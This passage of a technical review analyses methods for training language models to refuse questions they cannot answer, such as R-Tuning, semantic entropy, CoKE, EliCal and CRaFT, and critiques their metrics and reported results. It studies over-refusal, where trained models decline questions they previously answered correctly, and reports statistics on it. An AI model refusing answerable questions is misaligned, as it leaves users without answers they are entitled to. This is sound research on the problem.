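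Yang and colleagues' experiment with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, supports the same conclusion. A model that picks at random among four options has a 94% chance of getting at least one of ten samples right. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore put nearly every question the model guesses on in the known set, whereas MULTISAMPLE would give each one about three refusals for every answer. When they added 284 MMLU questions to the training data, CONFIDENCE-VERB scored only 14.64 for prudence on MMLU and 5.30 for over-refusal. MULTISAMPLE scored 78.95 for prudence, but it refused 44.61% of the questions that the model had initially answered correctly, and accuracy fell from 47.17% before refusal training to 33.73%.

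The highest honesty score is also not necessarily the best result for a user. The score gives equal weight to known and unknown questions, but the model initially got 74% of the TriviaQA test questions right. For every hundred test questions, MULTISAMPLE refused about four more than CONFIDENCE-VERB that the model used to get right, and only about two more that it could not answer, assuming both methods faced about the same number of unanswerable questions. That is a poor trade unless a wrong answer does considerably more harm than a correct one does good.

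The gain from CONFIDENCE-VERB seems to extend to other models. Five other chat models from the same period, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, had honesty scores between 68.53 and 74.37 after training, up from about 50 before. All of these models are now old, and each score is a single figure reported without the variation across runs.

Expected accuracy also depends on the answer key. Another of Yang and colleagues' examples asks whether Thomas Edison was afraid of the dark. The key's answer is yes, although Yang and colleagues found no conclusive evidence either way. The model answered no or that there was no evidence, so a program following the key would mark its responses wrong and assign a refusal. Keys are also expensive to write in specialist fields, which is the main reason for trying to do without them.

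### Entropy over the sampled answers

The simplest label of this kind is R-Tuning-U, a variant of R-Tuning that Zhang and colleagues tested alongside the original. They draw ten answers at temperature 0.7 and calculate the entropy of the answers, a measure of how spread out they are:

$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of samples that give answer $j$. For the Barenboim question,

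$$u = -(0.4\ln 0.4 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.28$$

The entropy of ten answers to a question is 0 if they are all the same and 2.30 if they are all different. Zhang and colleagues rank the training questions by entropy, then mark the more uncertain half "I am unsure" and the rest "I am sure".

A question's label therefore depends on the other questions in the dataset. If the model could answer 90% of them correctly, the rule would still label half of the dataset unsure. R-Tuning-U takes only the certainty label from the model's samples. It still needs the answer key because it uses the padding format, in which every target includes the correct answer.

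The table compares the two versions by average precision on the domains they trained on.

| Dataset | Model | R-Tuning | R-Tuning-U |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.23 | 93.33 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-7B | 93.64 | 94.39 |
| ParaRel | LLaMA-13B | 94.44 | 95.39 |
| MMLU | OpenLLaMA-3B | 24.96 | 24.60 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 59.05 | 64.69 |
| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 68.87 | 66.00 |

On ParaRel, the entropy labels do better than labels made from the answer key for every model, but by less than a point. On MMLU, they help one model by almost six points and hurt another by almost three, so the table gives no clear reason to prefer either kind of label. The more interesting result is that the entropy labels do about as well even though they were made without checking any answers.

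Zhang and colleagues also measured agreement at test time, by sampling ten answers to each question from an ordinarily fine-tuned model and using the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. R-Tuning-U beat this voting method in every in-domain test, for example by 95.39 to 89.40 on ParaRel with the 13B model. The researchers were surprised that a learned estimate did better than a direct measurement. However, the same kind of ordinary fine-tuning scored 94.00 on ParaRel without voting, so most of the six-point gap there reflects how poorly voting measured confidence.

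### Grouping answers by meaning

R-Tuning-U compares answers as strings of text, which works when each answer is a name or a letter but works less well when answers are sentences. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different strings, so a model that gave ten differently worded but correct sentences would have the maximum entropy of 2.30, the same as a model that gave ten different cities.

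Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, group the responses by meaning before calculating the entropy. A separate language model checks whether one response entails the other, given the question, and whether the entailment also holds in reverse. If both hold, the responses belong to the same group. With $M$ responses and $|C_i|$ of them in group $i$, the semantic entropy is

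$$SE = -\sum_i \frac{|C_i|}{M}\ln\frac{|C_i|}{M}$$

If the model answered the Barenboim question in ten differently worded sentences, the entropy over strings would be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would still be 1.28. If all ten sentences named Barenboim, the semantic entropy would be 0.

The method samples ten responses at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 to serve as the model's standard response. Questions whose entropy is above a chosen threshold get the target "I don't know the answer," and the rest get the standard response. Unlike R-Tuning-U, the method needs no answer key for either the label or the target.

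Tjandra and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four question sets, using 2,000 training questions and 500 validation questions from each. They score models by accuracy-engagement distance (AED), which measures how far a model is from answering everything correctly:

$$\text{AED} = \sqrt{\frac{P_w^2 + (1-P_c)^2}{2}}$$

AED ranges from 0 for a perfect model to 1 for a model that gets everything wrong, and a model that refuses everything scores 0.71. It penalises wrong answers only lightly. Relative to the reward for a correct answer, the penalty for a wrong one is $P_w/(1-P_c)$, which is 1 for a model that never refuses and falls as the model replaces wrong answers with refusals. Under AED, it is therefore never better to refuse a question that the model is more than 50% likely to get right.

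The in-domain averages below include two versions of semantic entropy. One uses DeBERTa, a small language model, to check entailment, and the other uses Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

| Labels | AED, sentences | AED, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.380 | 0.467 |
| Correctness of one answer (R-Tuning) | 0.399 | 0.469 |
| Entropy over strings (R-Tuning-U) | 0.521 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy, DeBERTa | 0.411 | 0.427 |
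| Semantic entropy, Llama-3-70B | 0.364 | 0.428 |

Grouping matters a lot for sentences but hardly at all for short answers. The quality of the grouping also matters. With DeBERTa as the checker, the trained model did worse on sentences than the original. Only the 70B checker produced an improvement, so the method avoids the need for an answer key but relies on a model almost nine times the size of the one being trained.

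In their introduction, Tjandra and colleagues claim to cut hallucination rates for sentence-length answers by up to 30.1%. That figure is the difference in AED between semantic entropy and R-Tuning-U, which did badly because it compared answers as strings. Compared with the original model, AED fell by about 4% for sentence-length answers and 8% for short ones. Tjandra and colleagues acknowledge that the original model did better in some single-dataset experiments. They suspect that 2,000 examples and a small LoRA update were not enough.

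They conclude that semantic entropy is a clearer training signal than correctness, but their experiment does not establish this. They tried nine thresholds for each entropy method and kept the one that did best on the in-domain validation set, the same set they used to measure in-domain performance. R-Tuning labels each question from a single answer and has no threshold to adjust. A fair comparison would have used expected accuracy over the same ten responses, with the best of nine thresholds chosen in the same way. The result does show that labelling questions by agreement among ten samples can work better than labelling them by the correctness of one.

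### Reading confidence from one answer

Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, and the token probabilities of a single answer contain some of the same information. If the model gives "Colin" a probability of 0.42 as its first token and "Davis" a probability of 0.96 as the next, then without drawing any samples, a program can multiply the two to find that the model would produce "Colin Davis" about 40% of the time.

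In *Teaching Large Language Models to Express Knowledge Boundary from Their Own Signals*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) build their method, CoKE, on this idea. The model gives one short answer to each question at temperature 0, and its confidence is the lowest probability of any token in the answer, here 0.42. They sort the TriviaQA training questions by confidence, label the bottom 10% unknown and the top 20% known, and discard the middle 70%, which leaves about 23,000 questions. As in Tjandra and colleagues' method, the target for a known question is the model's own answer.

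CoKE then trains the model on three prompts for each question. One asks whether the model knows the answer, one asks the question itself, and one asks whether the model is sure of a given answer. An extra term in the loss penalises squared differences between the probabilities of equivalent responses to the three prompts. Adding this term raised the share of TriviaQA questions on which the trained model's three responses agreed from 42.0% to 85.0%, but lowered in-domain performance by about half a point.

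Chen and colleagues score a model by averaging the share of questions it initially answered correctly and still gets right with the share it initially got wrong and now refuses or gets right. On TriviaQA with Llama2-Chat-7B, CoKE scored 76.1% and 74.0%, an average of 75.0. A comparison model trained to refuse the questions it had got wrong according to the answer key scored 80.8% and 78.0%, an average of 79.4. The gap was wider with the 13B model, where CoKE averaged 73.3 and the comparison model 82.0. Using the answer key clearly helped on the dataset that supplied the training questions, but most of the advantage disappeared on held-out datasets.

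The lowest token probability in an answer can be low even when the model is certain of the fact, because probability may be split between two ways of phrasing it. Semantic entropy was designed to avoid this problem, and Chen and colleagues limit it by using only short answers. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also takes its labels from inside the model, building its fine-tuning data from what it calls the model's internal beliefs. It aims to reduce both over-refusal and false answers.

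### When the model repeats a false answer

Agreement measures how consistently the model answers, so a label based on it can put a question in the known set when the model repeats a wrong answer. If all ten responses to the Barenboim question had named Colin Davis, the expected accuracy would be 0, and ABSOLUTE would assign a refusal. The entropy would also be 0, so every label based on agreement would put the question in the known set.

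Semantic-entropy training and CoKE would train the model to answer "Colin Davis", which reinforces the error. R-Tuning-U would use "Daniel Barenboim" followed by "I am sure" as the target, which trains the model to express certainty about a fact it has not learned.

How much this matters depends on how often models hold stable false beliefs. Yang and colleagues assume that a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is more likely to be made up, in which case it would vary between samples. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation ignores false beliefs and list this as a limitation. Neither group measured how common such beliefs are.

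Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*. They collected 567,647 training questions from five datasets and had several models each answer every question once at temperature 0 and another 20 times at temperature 1. Agreement is the share of the 20 responses that match the first answer in meaning, as judged by a larger model. Measuring it takes only one comparison per response, whereas semantic entropy requires sorting all the responses into groups.

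AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, agreement scored 90.20 on TriviaQA and 80.68 on Natural Questions, but only 62.93 on ParaRel and 55.40 on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

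On that last dataset, the model's wrong answers were nearly as stable as its right ones. Agreement differed from actual accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 4 on TriviaQA. A model that often repeats the same false answer would produce this pattern, although the scores alone can't prove this is the cause. The larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not solve the problem, scoring 56.62 on the same questions.

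TriviaQA is therefore an unusually favourable dataset for testing labels based on agreement. CoKE took all its training questions from TriviaQA, and Tjandra and colleagues used it as one of their four sources.

### Adding a few correctness labels

Ni and colleagues propose to keep the cheap agreement labels and correct them with a small number of labels from an answer key. Their method, EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration), predicts a confidence score from the question alone, before the model answers. Training adjusts a set of LoRA matrices and a small linear layer, which turns the model's internal state at the last token of the question, $\mathbf{h}$, into a score:

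$$\hat{c} = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h} + b$$

In the first stage, the target for each of the roughly 560,000 questions is its agreement, and the loss is the squared difference between target and prediction. The second stage continues from the same parameters with 1,000 questions and uses expected accuracy over the 20 responses as the target. For the Barenboim question, with the original counts, the first target would be 0.4, because four in ten responses match the model's most probable answer, Colin Davis. The second target would be 0.3. If every response had named Colin Davis, the first target would be 1 and the second would be 0.

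The table gives in-domain AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The average covers all five training datasets, weighted by their number of test questions.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | ParaRel | 2WikiMultihopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 samples, no training | 90.20 | 62.93 | 55.40 | 73.62 |
| Trained on agreement only | 86.23 | 62.05 | 54.36 | 71.19 |
| Trained on 1,000 correctness labels only | 68.75 | 78.61 | 76.17 | 73.41 |
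| EliCal, agreement then 1,000 correctness labels | 87.51 | 84.31 | 82.05 | 84.36 |
| Trained on 560,000 correctness labels only | 88.96 | 88.07 | 83.97 | 86.20 |

The second and last rows come closest to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of label, because they share the same questions, responses and trainable parameters and differ only in their targets. Correctness labels do better by 15 points on average, but the gap is less than three points on TriviaQA and almost 30 on 2WikiMultihopQA. An answer key helps most on datasets where agreement between samples is a poor guide to whether the model is right.

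With very few labels, EliCal reaches about 98% of the performance achieved with 560,000 correctness labels, according to Ni and colleagues. Guessing at random gives an AUROC of 50, so it is more informative to compare improvements over chance, and by that measure EliCal reaches about 95%. The in-domain scores may all be slightly high, because Ni and colleagues used the in-domain test set to choose which checkpoint of each trained model to keep.

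A thousand labels can't identify each of the model's false beliefs. A random sample of that size would include only about 300 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA. The second stage presumably learns which kinds of question produce stable errors and lowers the score for similar questions. It must learn more than the average difficulty of each dataset, because AUROC compares questions within the same dataset.

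Ni and colleagues also varied the number of samples behind each agreement label. When agreement was used directly at test time, its average score fell from 73.62 with twenty samples to 68.04 with two. EliCal scored 84.41 with two samples per question in its first stage and 84.36 with twenty. Errors in individual labels largely cancel out over half a million questions, so a developer with plenty of questions can skip most of the sampling. This may not hold for refusal-aware tuning, which usually has a few thousand questions and turns each noisy label into either an answer or a refusal.

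EliCal produces a score rather than a refusal. A program has to compare the score with a cut-off before letting the model answer, so the developer can change the cut-off without retraining.

The method also helped some models much less than others. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, EliCal averaged 79.54, only two points above the score from agreement among 20 samples. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it scored 74.80, while the same model trained on the 1,000 correctness labels alone scored 77.12. The first stage seems to have taught the model a misleading signal on this dataset, which training on the 1,000 labels did not fully correct.

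## Conflicting and stale labels

Taking more samples makes each label more accurate, but Zhu and colleagues blame over-refusal on two problems that remain even when every label is right for the initial model. The first is conflicting labels, which the paper calls "static conflict". The model can represent two questions almost identically even though the target for one is an answer and the target for the other is a refusal. The second is stale labels, or "dynamic conflict", which arise because fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer while the targets stay the same. Their method, CRaFT (Certainty Represented Knowledge Flow for Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning), tries to remove both kinds of example before refusal training.

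### Opposite targets for similar questions

A model converts a question into a hidden state, a list of numbers from which its last layer computes the probability of each possible next token. If two questions produce nearly the same hidden state, training the model to answer "I don't know" to one usually makes that answer more likely for the other too. This causes over-refusal when the model can answer the other question.

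Zhu and colleagues measure how often this could happen with the Conflict Rate for Similar Samples (CRSS):

$$\text{CRSS} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} \mathbf{1}\Big(\max_{j \in K} \cos(r_i, r_j) > \tau_{\text{sim}}\Big)$$

$U$ is the set of questions with refusal targets, $K$ is the set with answers, and $r_i$ is the hidden state for question $i$. Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction. Suppose $U$ has three questions, and their closest neighbours in $K$ have similarities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.93. At a threshold of 0.97, two of the three count as conflicts, so the rate is 67%.

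At that threshold, the paper finds substantial conflict in correctness-based training data across several combinations of model and dataset. Choosing examples by answer agreement as well as correctness lowers the conflict rate considerably on MMLU and somewhat less clearly on TriviaQA. The rate is comparable only between training sets of the same size, because a refusal question is more likely to have a close neighbour in a larger set of known questions. A similarity of 0.97 may also be less strict than it sounds when all the questions share one prompt template. The paper doesn't check whether the questions that the trained model wrongly refused had close neighbours in the refusal set, which would directly test whether these conflicts lead to wrong refusals.

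Why would correctness differ between two questions with nearly the same hidden state? Zhu and colleagues start from the model's last layer, which turns the state $r$ into token probabilities using weights $W$ and biases $b$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{W_i r + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{W_j r + b_j}}$$

They argue that a small change in $r$ can make the probability of the correct token drop suddenly, while the entropy of the whole distribution barely moves. The claim about sudden drops is wrong as stated. The gradient of the correct token's probability $p_t$ is

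$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial r} = p_t\Big(W_t - \sum_j p_j W_j\Big)$$

which is finite everywhere, so this probability is just as smooth a function of the state as the entropy is.

Two nearly identical questions can get opposite labels. Suppose the model gives options A and B probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 on one question, and 0.49 and 0.51 on the other. If A is correct both times, a threshold of 0.5 on the correct answer's probability puts the first question in the known set and the second in the unknown set, even though the entropy is the same for both.

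Correctness also depends on the answer key, which isn't part of the hidden state. A model might assign probability 0.9 to option A for two questions with nearly the same hidden state when the right answers are A and C. Correctness is then 0.9 for the first question and at most 0.1 for the second, and more sampling won't bring them closer. Entropy depends only on the state, so it must be nearly equal for both questions. If every known question in the training data has low entropy and every unknown one has high entropy, no question in one set can have nearly the same state as a question in the other.

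The argument holds only if there is a gap between the two groups. A single cut-off on entropy would also put some near-identical questions in different groups, so the benefit comes from discarding the questions in the middle. The mathematics also covers only token probabilities. For open questions, CRaFT compares whole sampled answers, and Zhu and colleagues assume that the same reasoning applies.

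### Answers that appear during training

Fine-tuning seldom gives a model many new facts, but it can make stored facts easier to produce. Zhu and colleagues read the literature as showing that supervised fine-tuning mainly refines and activates knowledge from pretraining. They cite Gekhman and colleagues, along with Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), to show that what a model can answer changes during fine-tuning.

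This could happen with many questions, because the model that Gekhman and colleagues tested answered many correctly only under some prompts or in some random samples. A little practice with the question format could move its answers to many of these from usually wrong to usually right.

Suppose the initial model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, so with a threshold of 0.5 the question's training target is "I don't know". After some training on other questions, the model would answer this one correctly 70% of the time, but the target stays the same. Each further pass over the example then lowers the probability of an answer that is now usually correct. The model may also learn to refuse other questions it knows equally well.

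### How CRaFT chooses its training data

CRaFT measures the initial model, trains it briefly to see how it changes, and then picks examples for the real training:

1. Measure the correctness $\mu$ and certainty $\sigma$ of the initial model's answers to every question in the source dataset.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions it already answers correctly and with confidence. Zhu and colleagues call this rehearsal training.
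3. Measure the copy on the same questions to get $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$.
4. Keep questions with $\mu$ at or above a threshold as candidates for answers. Of the rest, keep only those whose correctness fell during rehearsal as candidates for refusal.
5. From the candidates for answers, take those with the highest certainty. From the candidates for refusal, take those with the lowest certainty and change their targets to "I don't know".
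6. Discard the rehearsed copy and fine-tune the initial model on the selected examples.

For open questions, correctness is the expected accuracy over ten responses at temperature 1. Certainty is answer agreement, which CRaFT calculates by turning each response into a vector with a small sentence-embedding model and averaging the cosine similarity over all pairs. For multiple choice, correctness is the probability of the right option's letter, and certainty is the negative entropy of the option probabilities:

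$$\sigma = \sum_{o \in \{A,B,C,D\}} p(o)\ln p(o)$$

This is 0 when the model puts everything on one option and about −1.39 when it spreads its probability evenly. The change in correctness is

$$\Delta\mu = \tilde\mu - \mu$$

These two formulas correct misprints in the paper. The paper's entropy formula begins with a minus sign, although the text describes negative entropy and gives a range that ends at 0. The paper also defines the change in correctness as the new correctness minus the old certainty, which would mix two different quantities. A third misprint is in the preprint's algorithm listing, where the line that selects known questions takes them from the refusal candidates. The version Zhu and colleagues published in the AAAI proceedings in April 2025 has the correct line.

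The next table shows the procedure applied to four open questions. The measurements are invented. The correctness threshold is 0.5, and any two different names have a similarity of about 0.5.

| Question | Correct answer | $\mu$ before and after rehearsal | Agreement | Correctness-only target | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which river flows through Vienna? | Danube | 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | Danube | Danube |
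| Who composed *Norma*? | Bellini | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6 | refusal | discard |
| What is the largest city in Kazakhstan? | Almaty | 0.1, 0.0 | 0.9 | refusal | discard |
| Who designed Helsinki Central Station? | Eliel Saarinen | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | refusal | refusal |

Rehearsal removes the *Norma* question because the model seems to be learning the answer. The Kazakhstan question passes that filter, but the model names Astana nine times in ten, and because of this high agreement CRaFT selects less certain questions instead, like the one about Helsinki. CRaFT would probably also drop a known question that the model gets right only six times in ten, because it prefers known questions with higher agreement.

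Methods that label by agreement alone would train the model to repeat "Astana" in answer to the Kazakhstan question. CRaFT avoids this by checking the answer key, but it doesn't train the model to refuse such questions. This is a drawback because a model with many stable false beliefs would see few examples of refusing questions about them.

Questions that the model never gets right pose another problem. The paper's text and algorithm discard an unknown question if its correctness rose or stayed level, while a figure caption mentions only those that rose. The difference hardly matters for multiple choice, where probabilities almost never stay exactly the same. But when correctness is measured with ten samples, a question that starts at zero correct answers can't fall lower. The rule in the text would discard every such question, although these are the clearest cases for refusal, and keep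 only questions that the model sometimes gets right, so the caption's rule makes more sense for open questions.

### How far correctness drifts

Zhu and colleagues ran rehearsal on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with different numbers of examples to see how much fine-tuning changes a model. The table gives the share of questions whose correctness rose, calculated from their counts. "Weak" questions started with correctness below 0.5 and "strong" ones at 0.5 or above.

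| Dataset | Rehearsal examples | Weak questions that rose (%) | Strong questions that rose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 64.1 | 16.8 |
| MMLU | 500 | 62.8 | 23.2 |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 69.0 | 13.2 |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 68.6 | 9.5 |
| TriviaQA | 200 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 11.9 | 9.2 |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 22.5 | 3.9 |

The paper presents the 69% figure as confirmation that labels go stale. But the figure counts any rise in the right answer's probability, even from 0.02 to 0.03, so the model may still get most of these questions wrong. The MMLU result also looks less like new knowledge because the probability didn't rise for most of the strong questions, and rose for only about a third of questions across the whole dataset. These counts are consistent with rehearsal simply making the model's probabilities less extreme, which would raise a right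 answer at 0.05 and lower one at 0.95 without improving the model. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 MMLU questions raised the same model's accuracy only from 66.8% to 69.5%, which suggests that few of the weak questions became reliably answerable.

Sampling noise is a problem on TriviaQA. A question with a true success rate of 30% will score higher on a second set of ten samples about 40% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. A share of 12% could therefore be mostly chance. The rise to 22.5% after 8,000 examples looks more like a real effect of training. Measuring the initial model twice with no rehearsal in between would be a useful control, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

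The MMLU counts also don't match the stated size of the training set. The paper reports 5,000 MMLU training examples with four refusals for every answer, or 4,000 refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 5,175 weak questions, and 3,571 of them had risen after rehearsal on 1,000 examples, which leaves at most 1,604 for refusal targets. CRaFT must have used a threshold above 0.5, a smaller training set or a different mix. If the set was smaller, CRaFT differs from the correctness baseline in both the amount of training and the choice of questions.

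### What each filter adds in-domain

Zhu and colleagues tested each filter alone and both together. All the methods use correctness labels. "Agreement" adds selection by certainty, and "drift" adds the rehearsal-based filter. The scores are THS, which penalizes each wrong answer by the initial model's ratio of correct to wrong answers.

| Model and test set | Correctness only | With agreement | With drift | With both (CRaFT) |
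|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 20.4 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MMLU | 11.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, TriviaQA | 19.7 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 23.3 |

CRaFT helps Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MMLU far more than it helps in any other setting. Each filter helps on its own, and using both gives a gain of 13.6 points, more than the sum of their separate gains.

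With Llama-2-7B-chat on MMLU, agreement alone scores slightly higher than both filters together. However, all four scores are within two points of each other, and the test set has only 1,540 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about two points. Recalculating THS from the reported rates also gives 10.3 instead of 11.3 for the correctness baseline, and 10.7 instead of 11.5 for drift alone. These rounding or copying errors in the paper are about as large as the differences between methods, so this row is weak evidence about which filter is better.

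The TriviaQA results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are harder to attribute to chance, because the test set has more than 11,000 questions. Selecting by agreement alone lowered THS from 18.8 to 12.8, barely above the 12.0 that the untrained model scored when the prompt allowed it to refuse. Zhu and colleagues write that adding certainty brought significant gains on both multiple-choice and open questions, but their table contradicts this for one of the two models. Adding the drift filter raised the score to 21.5, although filtering by drift alone gave 20.5.

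The size of the rehearsal set also affected the score, more on MMLU than on TriviaQA. On MMLU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CRaFT scored 27.7 with 200 rehearsal examples, 28.4 with 500, 34.0 with 1,000 and 31.2 with 1,629. The main results use 1,000, the best of the four. With 200 or 500 examples, rehearsal added only about a point to the score from agreement alone. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B-chat, the score stayed between 23.2 and 23.9 for every size from 200 to 8,000.

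The rates behind the scores are surprising, given that CRaFT's stated purpose is to reduce over-refusal. The next table shows these rates for the correctness baseline and CRaFT as percentages of all test questions. The refused share is 100% minus the correct and wrong shares.

| Model and test set | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 63.9 → 53.3 | 21.6 → 9.6 | 14.5 → 37.1 |
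| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 45.4 → 43.5 | 13.2 → 10.9 | 41.4 → 45.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, MMLU | 44.5 → 43.9 | 39.6 → 36.4 | 15.9 → 19.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, TriviaQA | 41.3 → 38.5 | 18.3 → 12.9 | 40.4 → 48.6 |

CRaFT refuses more often than the baseline and gives fewer correct answers in all four settings. Its THS is higher because it also gives fewer wrong answers. On MMLU with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrong answers fall by 12.0 points and correct answers by 10.6. Refusing at random would be much worse, because about three in four of the baseline's answers were correct. But if a wrong answer is exactly as bad as a correct one is good, the net gain is only about one and a half points.

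These figures make it unlikely that over-refusal decreased, but they don't prove that it increased, because the paper doesn't report how many initially correct questions each model refused. The clearest sign of less over-refusal is in the results for agreement alone on TriviaQA, where correct answers rose from 45.4% to 49.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 41.3% to 45.2% for Llama-2-7B-chat. Wrong answers also rose, by 4.8 and 2.2 points respectively.

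The model refuses more after CRaFT filters out bad refusal examples, and the stated ratio of four refusals to one answer may partly explain why. If CRaFT replaces each discarded refusal question with another to keep that ratio, the model sees as many refusals as before, and they are more consistent with each other.

### Does rehearsal predict refusal training?

Rehearsal contains no refusals. The model practises answering questions it knows, under a plain prompt that doesn't mention refusing. In the real training, four in five targets are "I don't know", and the prompt includes an instruction to give that response if the model lacks the answer. If rehearsal improves the model's answer to a question, the real training may well not. Refusal targets could even make the correct answer harder for the model to produce.

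For open questions with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the real training also used a peak learning rate eight times higher than the rehearsal's and a training set ten times larger. This may partly explain why so few TriviaQA questions moved during rehearsal.

To test the prediction directly, Zhu and colleagues could have asked the model the same questions after refusal training, using the plain prompt so that it had to answer. They could then have compared the changes in correctness with those from rehearsal. If the two sets of changes don't match, the drift filter is removing the wrong questions, and any benefit comes from some other property of the questions it keeps.

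CRaFT removes unknown questions on which the model improves, but it applies no drift filter to known questions on which the model gets worse, even though their labels can also go stale. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's correct rate from 66.8% to 55.0% and raised its wrong rate from 33.2% to 38.1%. Selecting the most certain known questions probably protects against much of this, but the paper doesn't test it.

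Even if rehearsal predicts drift perfectly, discarding a question wastes that prediction. The *Norma* question rose from 0.4 to 0.7, so one could reasonably train the model to answer it. CRaFT instead trains on the extreme cases and leaves the model to infer the boundary between answering and refusing.

*Purging the Gray Zone* describes a similar one-off filter, GeoDe. It divides the source questions into known and unknown, trains a probe (a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states) on the two groups, and selects a subset for fine-tuning, with targets based on the probe's predictions. This deals with conflicting labels more directly than CRaFT, because questions with similar hidden states will mostly get the same prediction. But the probe uses hidden states from before refusal training, so its labels can also go stale.

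A lenient labelling rule offers some protection against stale labels with little extra work. *BARREL* (2025) samples answers under several different prompts and counts a question as known if even one of them is right. An answer that fine-tuning could bring out will probably appear at least once among many samples, so the question won't get a refusal target. However, the rule also counts lucky guesses as knowledge, especially on multiple-choice questions.

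### Relabelling between rounds

Instead of predicting how labels will change, a developer can train for a while, measure the model again and write new labels. Yang and colleagues set out a formal framework that would allow this. They describe alignment as a sequence of model versions

$$M_{t+1} = f(M_t, v(\cdot)), \qquad t \ge 1$$

where $M_1$ is the pretrained model, $f$ is a training method such as supervised fine-tuning, and $v$ is a function that scores responses. Each step is a complete round of training that produces a new version of the model. Llama 2-Chat, for example, went through five versions.

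The scoring function for honesty multiplies $k(x)$ by $c(x,y)$. $k(x)$ is 1 if the model knows the answer to question $x$ and −1 if it doesn't, and $c(x,y)$ is 1 for a correct response, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a refusal. A response scores 1 if the product is 1, which happens when it correctly answers a known question or refuses an unknown one, and 0 otherwise. In the simplest case of a stale label, $k(x)$ is −1 for the initial model, but training brings out the answer. A correct response then gives $-1 \times 1 = -1$ and scores 0, the same as a wrong answer. The remedy is to recalculate $k$ for each new version of the model.

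In their reported main experiments, Yang and colleagues build the labels only once, from answers sampled from the model before any honesty training ($M_t$), and then train once to get $M_{t+1}$. In a footnote, they leave comparisons across more rounds for future work. R-Tuning also labels and trains only once.

Relabelling is complicated because a model that has learned to refuse may refuse questions it could answer correctly. Suppose the first round trains the model to refuse the *Norma* question, and the developer then samples ten responses under a prompt that allows refusal. If eight are refusals, at most two can be correct, so the question keeps its refusal target even if the model would answer correctly seven times in ten when required to answer. Each round would then preserve the over-refusal from the previous round. The developer has to measure knowledge with a plain prompt, and even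 that may not work if the model has a strong tendency to refuse.

The three ways of dealing with stale labels differ mainly in when they measure the model:

| Remedy | When it measures the model | What happens to the *Norma* question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter once (CRaFT) | Before refusal training and after rehearsal | The developer discards it | Rehearsal may not predict drift during refusal training |
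| Relabel between rounds | Before each round | It gets an answer target in the next round | Refusals can hide what the model knows |
| Judge current answers | Throughout training | A correct answer earns credit as soon as it appears | The model must sometimes attempt an answer |

Filtering even once takes a fair amount of compute. Sampling ten answers to each of the 87,622 TriviaQA training questions takes about 876,000 responses, and CRaFT does this twice. Relabelling over three rounds would take 50% more responses than CRaFT if the developer measured every question each time, but they could measure only the few thousand questions kept in the training set.

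Training doesn't need a fixed label on each question if it scores the current model's answers, as in reinforcement learning with a reward for correct responses. *BARREL* uses labels from before training in its supervised stage and a factual reward in a later reinforcement learning stage. Min-loss training, a variant of R-Tuning, was an early attempt at something similar with supervised learning. It chose between an answer and a refusal based on their current losses, with mixed results.

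### Do later rounds help?

A search found no refusal methods from 2025 or 2026 that relabel their questions over several rounds, although such methods may exist. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

*Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (2025) applies repeated relabelling to classification tasks, including judging the sentiment of coronavirus texts and identifying green patents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini supplied the first labels, which the method refined over five rounds. Accuracy rose steadily on three difficult datasets, but this result came from a variant called "Oracle", a name that usually means the method has information an ordinary user would lack. Asking a language model to refine its own labels helped much less when it didn't know enough about the subject. Refusal training has an advantage because a developer with an answer key can check each new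 label instead of relying on the model's judgement.

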